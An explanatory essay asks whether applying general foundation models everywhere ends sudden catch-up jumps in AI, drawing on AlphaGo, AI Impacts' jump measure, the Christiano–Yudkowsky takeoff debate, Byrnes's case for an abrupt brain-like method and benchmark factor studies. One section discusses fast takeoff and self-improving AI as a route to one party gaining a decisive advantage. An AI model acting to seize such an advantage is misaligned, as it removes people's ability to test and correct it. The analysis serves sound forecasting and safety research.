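# Whether applying foundation models to every field ends sudden catch-up jumps in AI

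## What a catch-up jump is and why general models might end them

Progress in artificial intelligence usually appears as gradual improvement on some measure of performance, such as a chess rating or an error rate in image recognition, but occasionally the improvement is sudden. A *catch-up jump* is a sudden improvement in AI performance in one field that happens because someone applies methods that already existed elsewhere. A field here means a kind of task with its own measure of performance, such as Go, weather forecasting or proving theorems.

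In recent years developers have built *foundation models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. Users try each new version on almost everything within days of its release, which raises the question of whether AI still has catching up to do in any field. If none remain, later jumps would have to come from a new *general method*, a technique that raises performance in many fields at once. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was one such method.

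### Computer Go before and after AlphaGo

Go is a board game with about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, so a program cannot get far by checking every line of play. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had probably passed human beginners by 1987 (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). Few people worked on the problem, and most programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups (Grace, 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Grace's 2013 report also found that the best programs gained a bit under one stone a year in a yearly prize challenge against strong young players, who gave the computer free opening moves called handicap stones. That progress included one four-stone leap and one stretch of three years without any gain. The same report found that the leading program, Zen, gained close to one dan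 (one amateur rank) a year between 2009 and 2013.

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) says people had thought this was at least a decade away. A single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

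The central component came from image recognition. Convolutional networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small overlapping filters, had recently transformed that field, and the DeepMind team gave them the Go board as a 19 × 19 image. The first network learned from 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves. It got 57% right, compared with 44.4% for the best other group. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team used the improved copy to generate another 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained another network on them to estimate who would win. During play, a tree search of the kind that Go programs already used looked ahead through possible moves. It used the network trained on human games to choose which moves to consider,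 and the win-estimating network and quick simulated games to evaluate the resulting positions.

People disagree about how much of AlphaGo was new. Silver and colleagues call the combination novel. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is somewhere between them. He argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo would have been a purer case of transfer if DeepMind had simply applied its existing Atari-playing algorithm to Go. Instead, the designers had substantial Go expertise and developed the networks and their training with the game in mind. Computer Go had also produced ideas of its own. Silver and colleagues note that its previous breakthrough, Monte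 Carlo tree search, had led to advances in planning and scheduling.

Go had clearly lacked resources. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, by Brundage's count. The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, whereas programs at an event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Other groups were also starting to close the gap. One or two researchers at Facebook had improved a neural-network program by two or three dan within a few months. So AlphaGo fits the definition of a catch-up jump reasonably well, but it combined a borrowed method with a new design and a lot of hardware, and Go programs were already starting to use the borrowed method.

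### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

To compare leaps in different fields one needs a common unit. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace runs, uses *years of past progress*: how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. The calculation is

size of jump = (new level − old level) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the development counts as a 95-year jump. The size of the jump depends on which past period is used to set the trend, and AI Impacts leaves that choice to judgment.

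Chess offers an example of an ordinary jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* cites a 2007 leap in the ratings of the best chess programs, worth a bit over five years of progress. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the leap at four years and dates it to 2008. Part of it came from faster hardware. The Swedish association that kept the ratings list moved to faster computers around when a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and Grace reports that the change of hardware raised the average program's rating by 120 points. The best programs had gained about 50 points a year since 1985, so the new computers alone were worth more than two years of progress.

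AI Impacts wrote that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures people care about, having verified around five at the time. It later found at least one such jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. But it had picked those trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and it treats the result as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

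The sources give no figure for the size of the leap in Go, but match results allow a rough estimate. The single-machine AlphaGo gave the strong program Crazy Stone four free moves, or handicap stones, and still won 77% of the games. Each stone offsets roughly one amateur rank, and a 77% winning rate is worth about one more, which puts AlphaGo about five ranks ahead. The version that played Fan Hui beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which adds a sixth rank. At the past rate of one dan a year, six ranks equal about six years of progress. The figure may be higher, because Brundage mentions that the trend had slowed shortly before. It may also be lower, because the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. On any of these estimates, the best-known catch-up jump in AI probably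 falls short of the ten-year mark.

The measure does not work for a field that nobody has tried, because any gain from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts therefore sets these cases aside. Yet catch-up jumps should be most dramatic in completely neglected fields. In an interview with Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace imagined a game called "shmess", much like chess, for which nobody writes a program until chess programs have improved for decades. The first serious attempt at shmess would then go from nothing to very good, because most of the work would already have been done for chess.

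### How developers make a general model

A foundation model starts with *pretraining*. The developer trains a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, often with images as well. Each error leads to a slight adjustment of the network's weights, the billions of numbers that shape its behaviour. The developer doesn't need to target a particular field, because the network has to pick up some chemistry and some law to get better at predicting chemistry papers and court judgments.

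The next stage is reinforcement learning on *checkable tasks*, whose results a computer can verify quickly and automatically, such as code with tests or formal proofs. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. AlphaGo went through the same two stages on a single game, first imitating humans and then practising against an outcome that a machine could score. A general model instead practises on many kinds of problem, and some of the skill carries over to problems outside the set. How much carries over is uncertain, and it should matter most in fields where nobody can check an answer easily.

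The developer then releases the model with *fixed weights*, and every user gets the same copy. During a session, the model can use documents, instructions and software tools that the user supplies, but its weights do not change. A model that spends a month on one company's accounts does not become lastingly better at them, except through notes that it or someone else stores for later sessions. The model itself improves only in the next round of training, and the new version becomes available to every field on the same day.

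### Two senses of universal application

"Applying foundation models to every field" can mean two things. One is that people use a single general model everywhere. Trying it on a new field then takes almost no effort, because someone with a problem in patent law or soil chemistry can type it in. A field is therefore unlikely to be neglected for decades until a well-funded team takes it up, as happened in the past.

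In the other sense, researchers repeat one recipe on each field's own data. For example, they train a new network on weather records or measurements of gene activity to produce a *field-specific foundation model*. Only the recipe is general. Brundage made this distinction in 2016, when he described progress up to AlphaGo as "general approaches for building narrow systems". In a later review of his forecasts, he explained that the Atari programs of the time worked this way, with researchers training a new copy of the same untrained system on each game.

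The distinction matters because a field can still be neglected in the second sense. Somebody has to gather the data, pay for the computing and decide that the field is worth the trouble, as was the case in Go. Suppose a general model forecasts some crop disease poorly, while a network trained on twenty years of field records would do well. Until a team builds that network, forecasts of the disease will be worse than existing methods allow, even if many people ask a chatbot about it.

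### The exhaustion claim

The argument that catch-up jumps are over, called the *exhaustion claim* from here on, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past jumps came from neglect. A field leapt because nobody had yet put serious effort into applying methods that worked elsewhere.
2. General models now reach every field at once.
3. So no field lies far below what existing methods can do.

Therefore only new general methods can cause jumps.

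Large jumps in fields that already had plenty of attention would count against the premise about neglect if no new general method explained them. Chess is a mild example. It had already had decades of steady work when, on a rating list that held hardware constant, Grace found two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008. Both coincided with new versions of one program, Rybka. A defender could fairly reply that the jump in chess was still small, but four years of progress in a busy field is close to the six or so estimated above for a neglected one. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about very large jumps, and Go may not be an example of those.

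A low *transfer share* would be good evidence against the premise about reach. Transfer share is the part of general AI progress that reaches a field without work aimed at that field. If new models kept improving at mathematics and programming while their scores in some other field stayed flat until developers collected data for it, general models would be reaching that field only in the sense that people can ask them about it. Fields whose data never enter a general model, or whose tasks it has no means of carrying out, would also be evidence against the premise.

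The third premise follows from the second only if trying a method on a field gets most of what the method can give. Evidence against this would be a team taking a published model or recipe, adding data, computing power or careful engineering, and quickly getting far ahead of everyone. AlphaGo's test results show how this could happen. The same basic deep learning design was used on all hardware, but by Brundage's reading its rating ran from about 2,200 on the smallest to well over 3,000 on the largest. On the smallest, it would have been only slightly stronger than its rivals. Silver and colleagues count 230 points as one amateur rank, so the difference is more than three ranks.

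The conclusion also requires computing power to grow fairly smoothly, which the premises don't establish. A sudden increase could cause a jump in a field that nobody had neglected, with no new method, as it partly did on the Swedish chess list. AI Impacts gives a reason to expect smooth growth. If extra hardware is a cheap way to improve results, developers should already be using a lot of it, and a jump would require the opportunity to appear all at once.

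### What past jumps say about very powerful AI

The size of jumps matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. According to AI Impacts, a large jump on the way to AGI would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that a single deployment settles a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It explains that gradual progress leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, whereas a sudden leap gives no such warning, so safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

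Go is often cited as an example of a sudden leap, but the exhaustion claim is a reason to discount it. Astral Codex Ten compares neglect to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to have a sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had strangely neglected sales for years. AI companies already try to make their models useful. AI Impacts applies a similar test to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned several games. It would treat a jump there as evidence for jumps near AGI only if people had already been trying to improve the measure that jumped.

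Even if the claim is right, it does not rule out a sudden leap to very powerful AI, but the leap would have to come from a new general method. Such a method would improve AI in many fields at once, whereas AlphaGo improved it in one. There is little evidence on how abrupt the gains from such methods are. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of deep learning, did not reduce error rates by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but it had only two years of competition results from which to estimate that rate.

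## The argument that no neglected fields remain, and the objections to it

The claim that no neglected fields remain is a special case of an older argument about why technology usually improves gradually. Paul Christiano made that argument in an essay on how quickly AI would become very powerful, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2021. They mostly discussed the economy and the last steps before very powerful AI, but neglect comes up throughout.

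### Why profit should leave few fields neglected

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to figure out than the thing itself. If many people want the result, somebody will build the worse version first, and the better one will be a modest improvement. Applying this to AI as a whole, he argued that somewhat weaker systems should already be transforming the economy before the most powerful ones arrive, so he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

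All of this depends on people trying to make AI useful. The essay illustrates this with human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet only humans build nuclear plants, which looks like an enormous jump from a small change. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss, Christiano argues that natural selection favoured reproductive success rather than the ability to build things, and that a trait can change very fast when nothing is selecting for it. He thinks the same is true of technology, where features that engineers are not trying to improve "change rapidly all the time". AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so on this view usefulness should rise steadily.

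In the 2021 discussion, Christiano made the same point about money, arguing that it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. He used "pull an AlphaGo" to mean taking over a field where a lone programmer holds the record by bringing in a large laboratory. That stops working once an industry has spent heavily, because competitors have already made the cheap improvements. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected something more like trillions by the time AI was automating much of that research.

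A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the argument, and Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation starts small and has little effect, but it attracts people and money as it improves, so it has usually become an industry by the time its effects are large. He thought deep learning was already well into this process, because new ideas increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

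Christiano also estimated the size of the jump in Go. He put a later version of AlphaGo about 3,200 Elo points (the usual unit for rating players) above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and testing a program against closely related ones tends to exaggerate differences at the top. After allowing for both, he said seven to nine years and then settled on about ten, up from the five he had given earlier in the same conversation.

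His final figure is larger than the roughly six years estimated above for the version that beat Fan Hui, mainly because it includes two more years of work by the same well-funded team. The larger figure makes Go a better example of a very large jump. It also fits Christiano's argument that the jump was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in playing Go well.

### Whether earlier versions soften a jump

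Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker earlier version nearly always exists. But he replies that people can find one after any event, and that finding it tells them little about how abrupt the event was. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, it had almost reached one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

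Yudkowsky explains that progress passes through several stages, any of which can be uneven. A better design may produce a much more capable system, and a slightly more capable system may have a much larger effect on the world. He expects something like this once AI can improve itself, and compares it to a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each round of splitting is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 rounds. If the factor is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold, though the two reactors are built almost identically. He counts AlphaGo as a milder case.

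Yudkowsky also doubts that every promising approach gets funded. In 2015 companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a *secret*, something that people could know but few do. He thinks Christiano's view depends on there being no large secrets on the path to powerful AI, so that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thinks this describes a few mature industries, such as chip-making, but not technology in general.

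Christiano responded by asking for examples and forecasts. He argued that if prototypes often went straight from useless to enormously valuable, this should be happening in ordinary industries, and he knew of almost no cases that came close apart from nuclear weapons. He forecast that revenue from Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer, would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. That is honest, but neither outcome would be strong evidence for a view that allows both.

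Yudkowsky and Christiano did clearly disagree on one question, which was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Later in 2021, Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, while Christiano at first put it below 4%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about four, though neither of them had expected it. It isn't a clear case of catching up, because both companies used general language models trained to reason at length, and that training was itself a new general method.

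Another of Christiano's forecasts tested whether profit attracts competition quickly. By his account, the chip company Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times their cost. He expected rivals to erode this margin and Nvidia's shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company by 2025. Evidently a lead can last for years even when everyone can see the profits. This weakens the inference that if people would pay for something, somebody has already done it, although a lasting lead is not the same as a sudden jump in performance.

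In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the speed of capability gain as one of three main points of dispute among forecasters. They also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when powerful AI will arrive and how risky it will be.

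### How the boundary of a field decides whether it was crowded

Whether AlphaGo's jump happened in a neglected field depends on how broadly one defines the field, because few people worked on computer Go in 2015 but a great many worked on software. A reader who commented on the published discussions raised this objection to Christiano's argument in general. Aeroplanes were an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers took them up, but flight was fairly crowded if one includes balloons and airships. A start-up that beats a large company can likewise look like a newcomer in a busy industry or like the only firm working on its particular problem.

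New techniques make the difficulty worse, because hardly anyone is working on a technique when it first appears. Suppose a small group invents technique X and jumps ahead of a huge industry. A defender of Christiano's view can say afterwards that the relevant field was X, which was uncrowded, so the jump came from neglect. If defenders can always say this, no jump could count against the premise that past jumps came from neglect.

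Christiano answered that progress should be judged by results people care about. He would be surprised if an obscure technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something important, and he thinks such cases account for a small share of progress. In his experience, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice it and invest well before it pulls ahead. Another commenter pointed out that progress in narrow fields should be jumpier anyway, since good and bad years average out across a broad field. This reconciles some of the examples, but it also means a smooth trend in AI as a whole could hide a sudden jump in one very important field.

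Anyone who claims that no neglected fields remain should define each field before any jump occurs, and by a task rather than a technique. If the task is carrying a person through the air, the Wright brothers' aeroplane made no jump in 1903, because its longest flight that year lasted less than a minute and airships had already flown much further. That fits Christiano's account of how new technologies start.

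Predicting the shape into which a protein folds is a harder case for Christiano. Dozens of research groups were already competing at it when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 moved far ahead of them in 2020. Yudkowsky describes AlphaFold 2 as a combination of many pieces, most of which had precedents elsewhere in AI. It was a large jump in a field that was crowded if measured by the number of groups. But most of those groups were academic, so the field may have had little engineering effort and computing power. Christiano said he did not know how large the community was.

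A defender of the argument needs to say in advance where a field ends and what makes it crowded (people, money or computing power). The measure matters too. Many groups had worked on raising programs' scores at Atari games, but fewer had worked on reducing the practice the programs needed, and a program called EfficientZero made a sudden jump on that second measure in 2021.

### Byrnes's case for an abrupt new method

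The researcher Steven Byrnes makes the best-developed case for a technique X in AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method that nobody has discovered and that large language models (the text-trained foundation models behind today's chatbots) lack. He expects AI built on this method to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run.

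Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the rather small human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles the tasks it evolved for. So a learning method this capable exists, and neuroscientists do not know how it works.

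Byrnes expects a brain-like system to arrive abruptly because it would learn differently from language models. In his account, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. This makes them useful early, because they can repeat what people already know, but it helps much less beyond the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would instead start from nothing and work its way up, as AlphaZero did, so it would look useless for most of its development. Byrnes argues that anything able to stop such a system short of superhuman ability would also have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. He guesses that getting from useful work to superhuman ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models cross the same distance, puts it at millions of person-years.

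He also expects the method to need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card to train a system at human level. If that is right, Christiano's argument against jumps would not hold here, because it relies on money and attention arriving while a technology is still mediocre. This technology would attract neither until it was nearly finished, and a small group could afford to finish it.

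One objection is that somebody would already have found a method this valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is extreme, but cites a few things people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Another objection is that language models will discover the new method themselves as part of gradual progress. Writing in 2025, Byrnes expected them to help only as earlier research tools such as Google have. If they do more, they might find the method or make it a smaller leap.

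Byrnes argues that people who expect gradual progress even with a new method need an obstacle that lets the method do impressive things but then keeps it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. This is the weakest part of his argument, because engineers often discover obstacles only when they build a system, and nobody has built one that uses this method. His figure of 30 person-years is also a guess, as he says himself. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that neuroscience is an old field that has not yet found the brain's central method, if there is one, so there is no strong reason to expect it within five or ten years. Byrnes himself estimates that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away.

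Even if Byrnes is right, the exhaustion claim would still hold, because his method would be a new general method. It would even strengthen the claim in one respect. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn each new field by itself, just as a person can take up industrial design without a redesigned brain, so specialist developers would have little left to do. But if he is right, anyone who infers from the claim that progress will be gradual from now on would be badly wrong.

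### How much transfer the claim requires

Christiano's argument covers fields where many people are working for profit. General models have spread the use of AI across fields much faster than they have spread that kind of work, so whether a neglected field keeps up depends on its transfer share.

A simple calculation shows how high that share has to be. The figures are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose general progress adds *g* points a year in fields on which developers work. A neglected field with transfer share *s* gains only *s* × *g* points a year. If it starts level with the others, then after *T* years it has fallen behind by

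gap = *T* × *g* × (1 − *s*).

Now a team applies the existing methods properly and closes the gap at once. To express the jump in years of past progress, divide the gap by the field's own earlier rate, *s* × *g*. The *g* cancels out:

jump = *T* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

| Years without aimed work (*T*) | Transfer share (*s*) | Gap, in years of general progress | Jump, in years of the field's past progress |
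|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 months | about 7 months |

If a field gets a third of all general progress without any work aimed at it, five years without such work are enough for a ten-year jump, which would be as large as Christiano's estimate for Go. The field would still have improved during those years, and users may have been asking models about it every day. The jump looks large partly because it is measured in years of the field's earlier trend, and the same gap counts as more years when that trend was slow. Even so, the team's work puts the field more than three years of general progress ahead of where it had been.

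With a share of 0.9, the jump would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary new release. The jump stays below one year only if *s* is greater than *T* ÷ (*T* + 1), which is about 0.83 after five years and 0.67 after two. For the exhaustion claim to hold, therefore, the transfer share must be close to one or every field must be the target of frequent work, regardless of how many people use general models.

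The formula simplifies real fields by treating catch-up as instantaneous. If closing the gap takes several years, a graph will show a steep slope instead of a step. With *T* = 5, *s* = 1/3 and three years of catching up, the field would advance at about six times its earlier rate until it caught up. The formula also assumes that existing methods can close the whole gap and that the transfer share stays constant. As *s* approaches zero, the jump grows without limit, a problem with this way of measuring that Grace's imaginary game of shmess illustrates.

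Test scores that rise together also don't directly measure the transfer share. The scores may rise because skills carry over from one field to another, which the research group Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, or because developers are working on all the tested fields at once, which it calls a "contingent" world. In a contingent world, a field that nobody tests could have a low transfer share even while every published score went up.

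### Jumps from other causes

A high transfer share would not establish the claim's conclusion that only new general methods can cause jumps, because there are at least four other possible causes besides neglect and new general methods.

A burst of spending could still cause a sudden jump in a field where a general model already does fairly well. When Yudkowsky asked how one would measure the progress from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, Christiano remarked that it had involved spending 100 times as much. GPT-3 used largely the same design as GPT-2 and was better at a wide range of tasks, so most of the improvement came from scale. Christiano said that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of research spending over all time to $1 trillion in a single year. He thinks this unlikely, and multiplying a budget by 100 does get harder as the budget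 grows. But it remains easy in a small field, where one company could spend 100 times as much as the few research grants that had supported it.

**A new dataset or simulator.** In 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to picture a world ten years on in which AI was important but not yet AGI. Yudkowsky imagined that its successes would come where a program could practise against itself or where developers could collect enormous amounts of data. A field with neither may be doing as well as existing methods allow, because the methods have nothing to learn from. If engineers then built an accurate simulator of a chemical plant, a program could run millions of trials in it, and control of such plants might improve very quickly with an old training method. The field could be called neglected until then, although the simulator may have taken years of steady work by people who knew exactly what they needed.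 Trying each new general model on the problem would not have produced the simulator any sooner.

Users can get better results from a released model by giving it better tools, having it check its own work, or running many attempts and keeping the best. Yudkowsky compared this to an AI system that only starts working when somebody tells its developers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens "all the time" in individual projects, but he did not expect it at the leading edge, where people have already found the easy gains. His answer is reasonable for programming, which whole companies work on, but many smaller fields have no dedicated group. In those fields, the best result on record may come from someone who typed the question into a chatbot once, and the first careful attempt could easily beat it.

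Steady improvement can look sudden when a measure counts a task only if every step succeeds. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. AI Impacts found a similar effect in its study of past technologies, which counts the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, as a jump in the speed of crossing. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years, but they could not fly far enough to cross, so their earlier progress did not appear in the record.

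A defender might dismiss jumps of this kind as products of the scoring, and sometimes they are. In those cases, a measure that gives partial credit will show a smooth trend. But often the customer needs the whole task done. Yudkowsky's example was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations very well and is worth almost nothing, because nobody can safely let it drive alone. Handling the last 1% would be a real jump in usefulness for the car's owner, even if the engineers had been improving it at the same pace for a decade.

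## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score new models, are an obvious source of evidence about the transfer share. If one general ability improves performance in every field, scores in different fields should rise together and the same models should lead in almost all of them. Both are broadly true, but the pattern would look much the same if developers worked on every tested field at once.

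### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and tests on one scale

It is hard to compare models over several years because benchmarks wear out. An old model gets almost nothing right on a hard mathematics test, a recent one gets almost everything right on an easy language test, and few models have taken both. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index solves this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is from all the scores at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

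score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores change around that point. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%.

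The fitting procedure starts by giving all models the same capability and all benchmarks the same difficulty. It then adjusts these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. The easy benchmark gives the gap between A and B, and the hard one gives the gap between B and C, so all three can go on the same scale. Only the differences between values are meaningful, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

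Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit for a method that describes each model with a single number, a simplifying assumption that they concede is false. Some of the errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

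The index can't establish that a general ability exists, because its equation assumes a single ability. Finding out how many separate abilities the scores reflect requires a method that doesn't fix the number in advance.

### How much of the variation one ability explains

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applies this method to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even across tests of graduate-level science, programming, mathematics and game-playing, so it appears to reflect general ability.

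The next component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at *agentic* tasks, in which a model operates a computer or works through a series of actions, and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who recognised them as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding at the time, which suggests the component is real despite its borderline size.

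The other half of the variation is harder to interpret. Burnham found that the remaining components were about as small as noise. But a skill that only one benchmark measures would also look like noise, because a component stands out only when scores on several benchmarks move together. This is likely for skills in neglected fields, because few people build tests for them. Burnham also filled in missing scores by copying from the five most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike across benchmarks than they are.

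Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models, using only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Still, a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

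Some of this agreement comes simply from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will lose to a model from 2025 on almost any test, even if the two tests measure unrelated skills that developers happened to improve over the same years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect on 19 models with scores on all of five well-known benchmarks. One component explained 90% of the variation in the raw scores. After Krakauer removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicts, it still explained 77%. (These figures are higher than Burnham's partly because five similar benchmarks are much easier to summarise than several dozen.)

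Differences in model size also explain part of the correlation between scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 kinds of reasoning task and 4,395 models with downloadable weights, a far larger sample than Burnham's. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for the number of weights in each model. Statistical tests supported five or six separate factors, whereas Burnham's data supported one or two. Correlations between pairs of tasks varied widely, from 0.93 for two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list to 0.11 for a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars.

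Neither age nor size explains all of the agreement. The rest could come from differences between laboratories rather than from a single ability. A laboratory with more money, better data and better engineers would be ahead of the trend in every field it worked on, even if its work in one field did little to help another.

The general factor may also be weakening as models diverge. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models from the year to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length, one component explained 64%. Krakauer treats the later figure as tentative because it comes from only four models.

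Models' scores on standard benchmarks may not predict their scores on an unusual test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. But when up to ten models took a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the taker completes a grid of shapes, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to prove that the abilities are unrelated, but such exceptions are worth looking for because a developer who watched only the standard benchmarks would have no warning of them.

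### How a high correlation can hide a low transfer share

More fundamentally, correlations are limited evidence about the transfer share because they show whether two fields move together but not whether they move by the same amount.

Suppose a new model comes out each year, and developers work hard on programming but ignore some other field. The scores below are invented, and a point is equally hard to gain on either test.

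| Model | Programming | Neglected field |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Year 1 | 40 | 25 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 35 |

The two columns correlate perfectly, and a component analysis would find a single ability. But the neglected field gains only a quarter as much as programming, so its transfer share is 1/4. After three years it is 45 points behind programming. By the earlier formula, closing that gap at once would be a nine-year jump, close to Christiano's estimate for Go.

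The Epoch index would not reveal the problem either. Its fitting procedure would give the neglected test a shallow slope, and Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's questions. But a test can also have a shallow slope because little of the general progress reaches its field. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring how much the field improves when developers do work on it.

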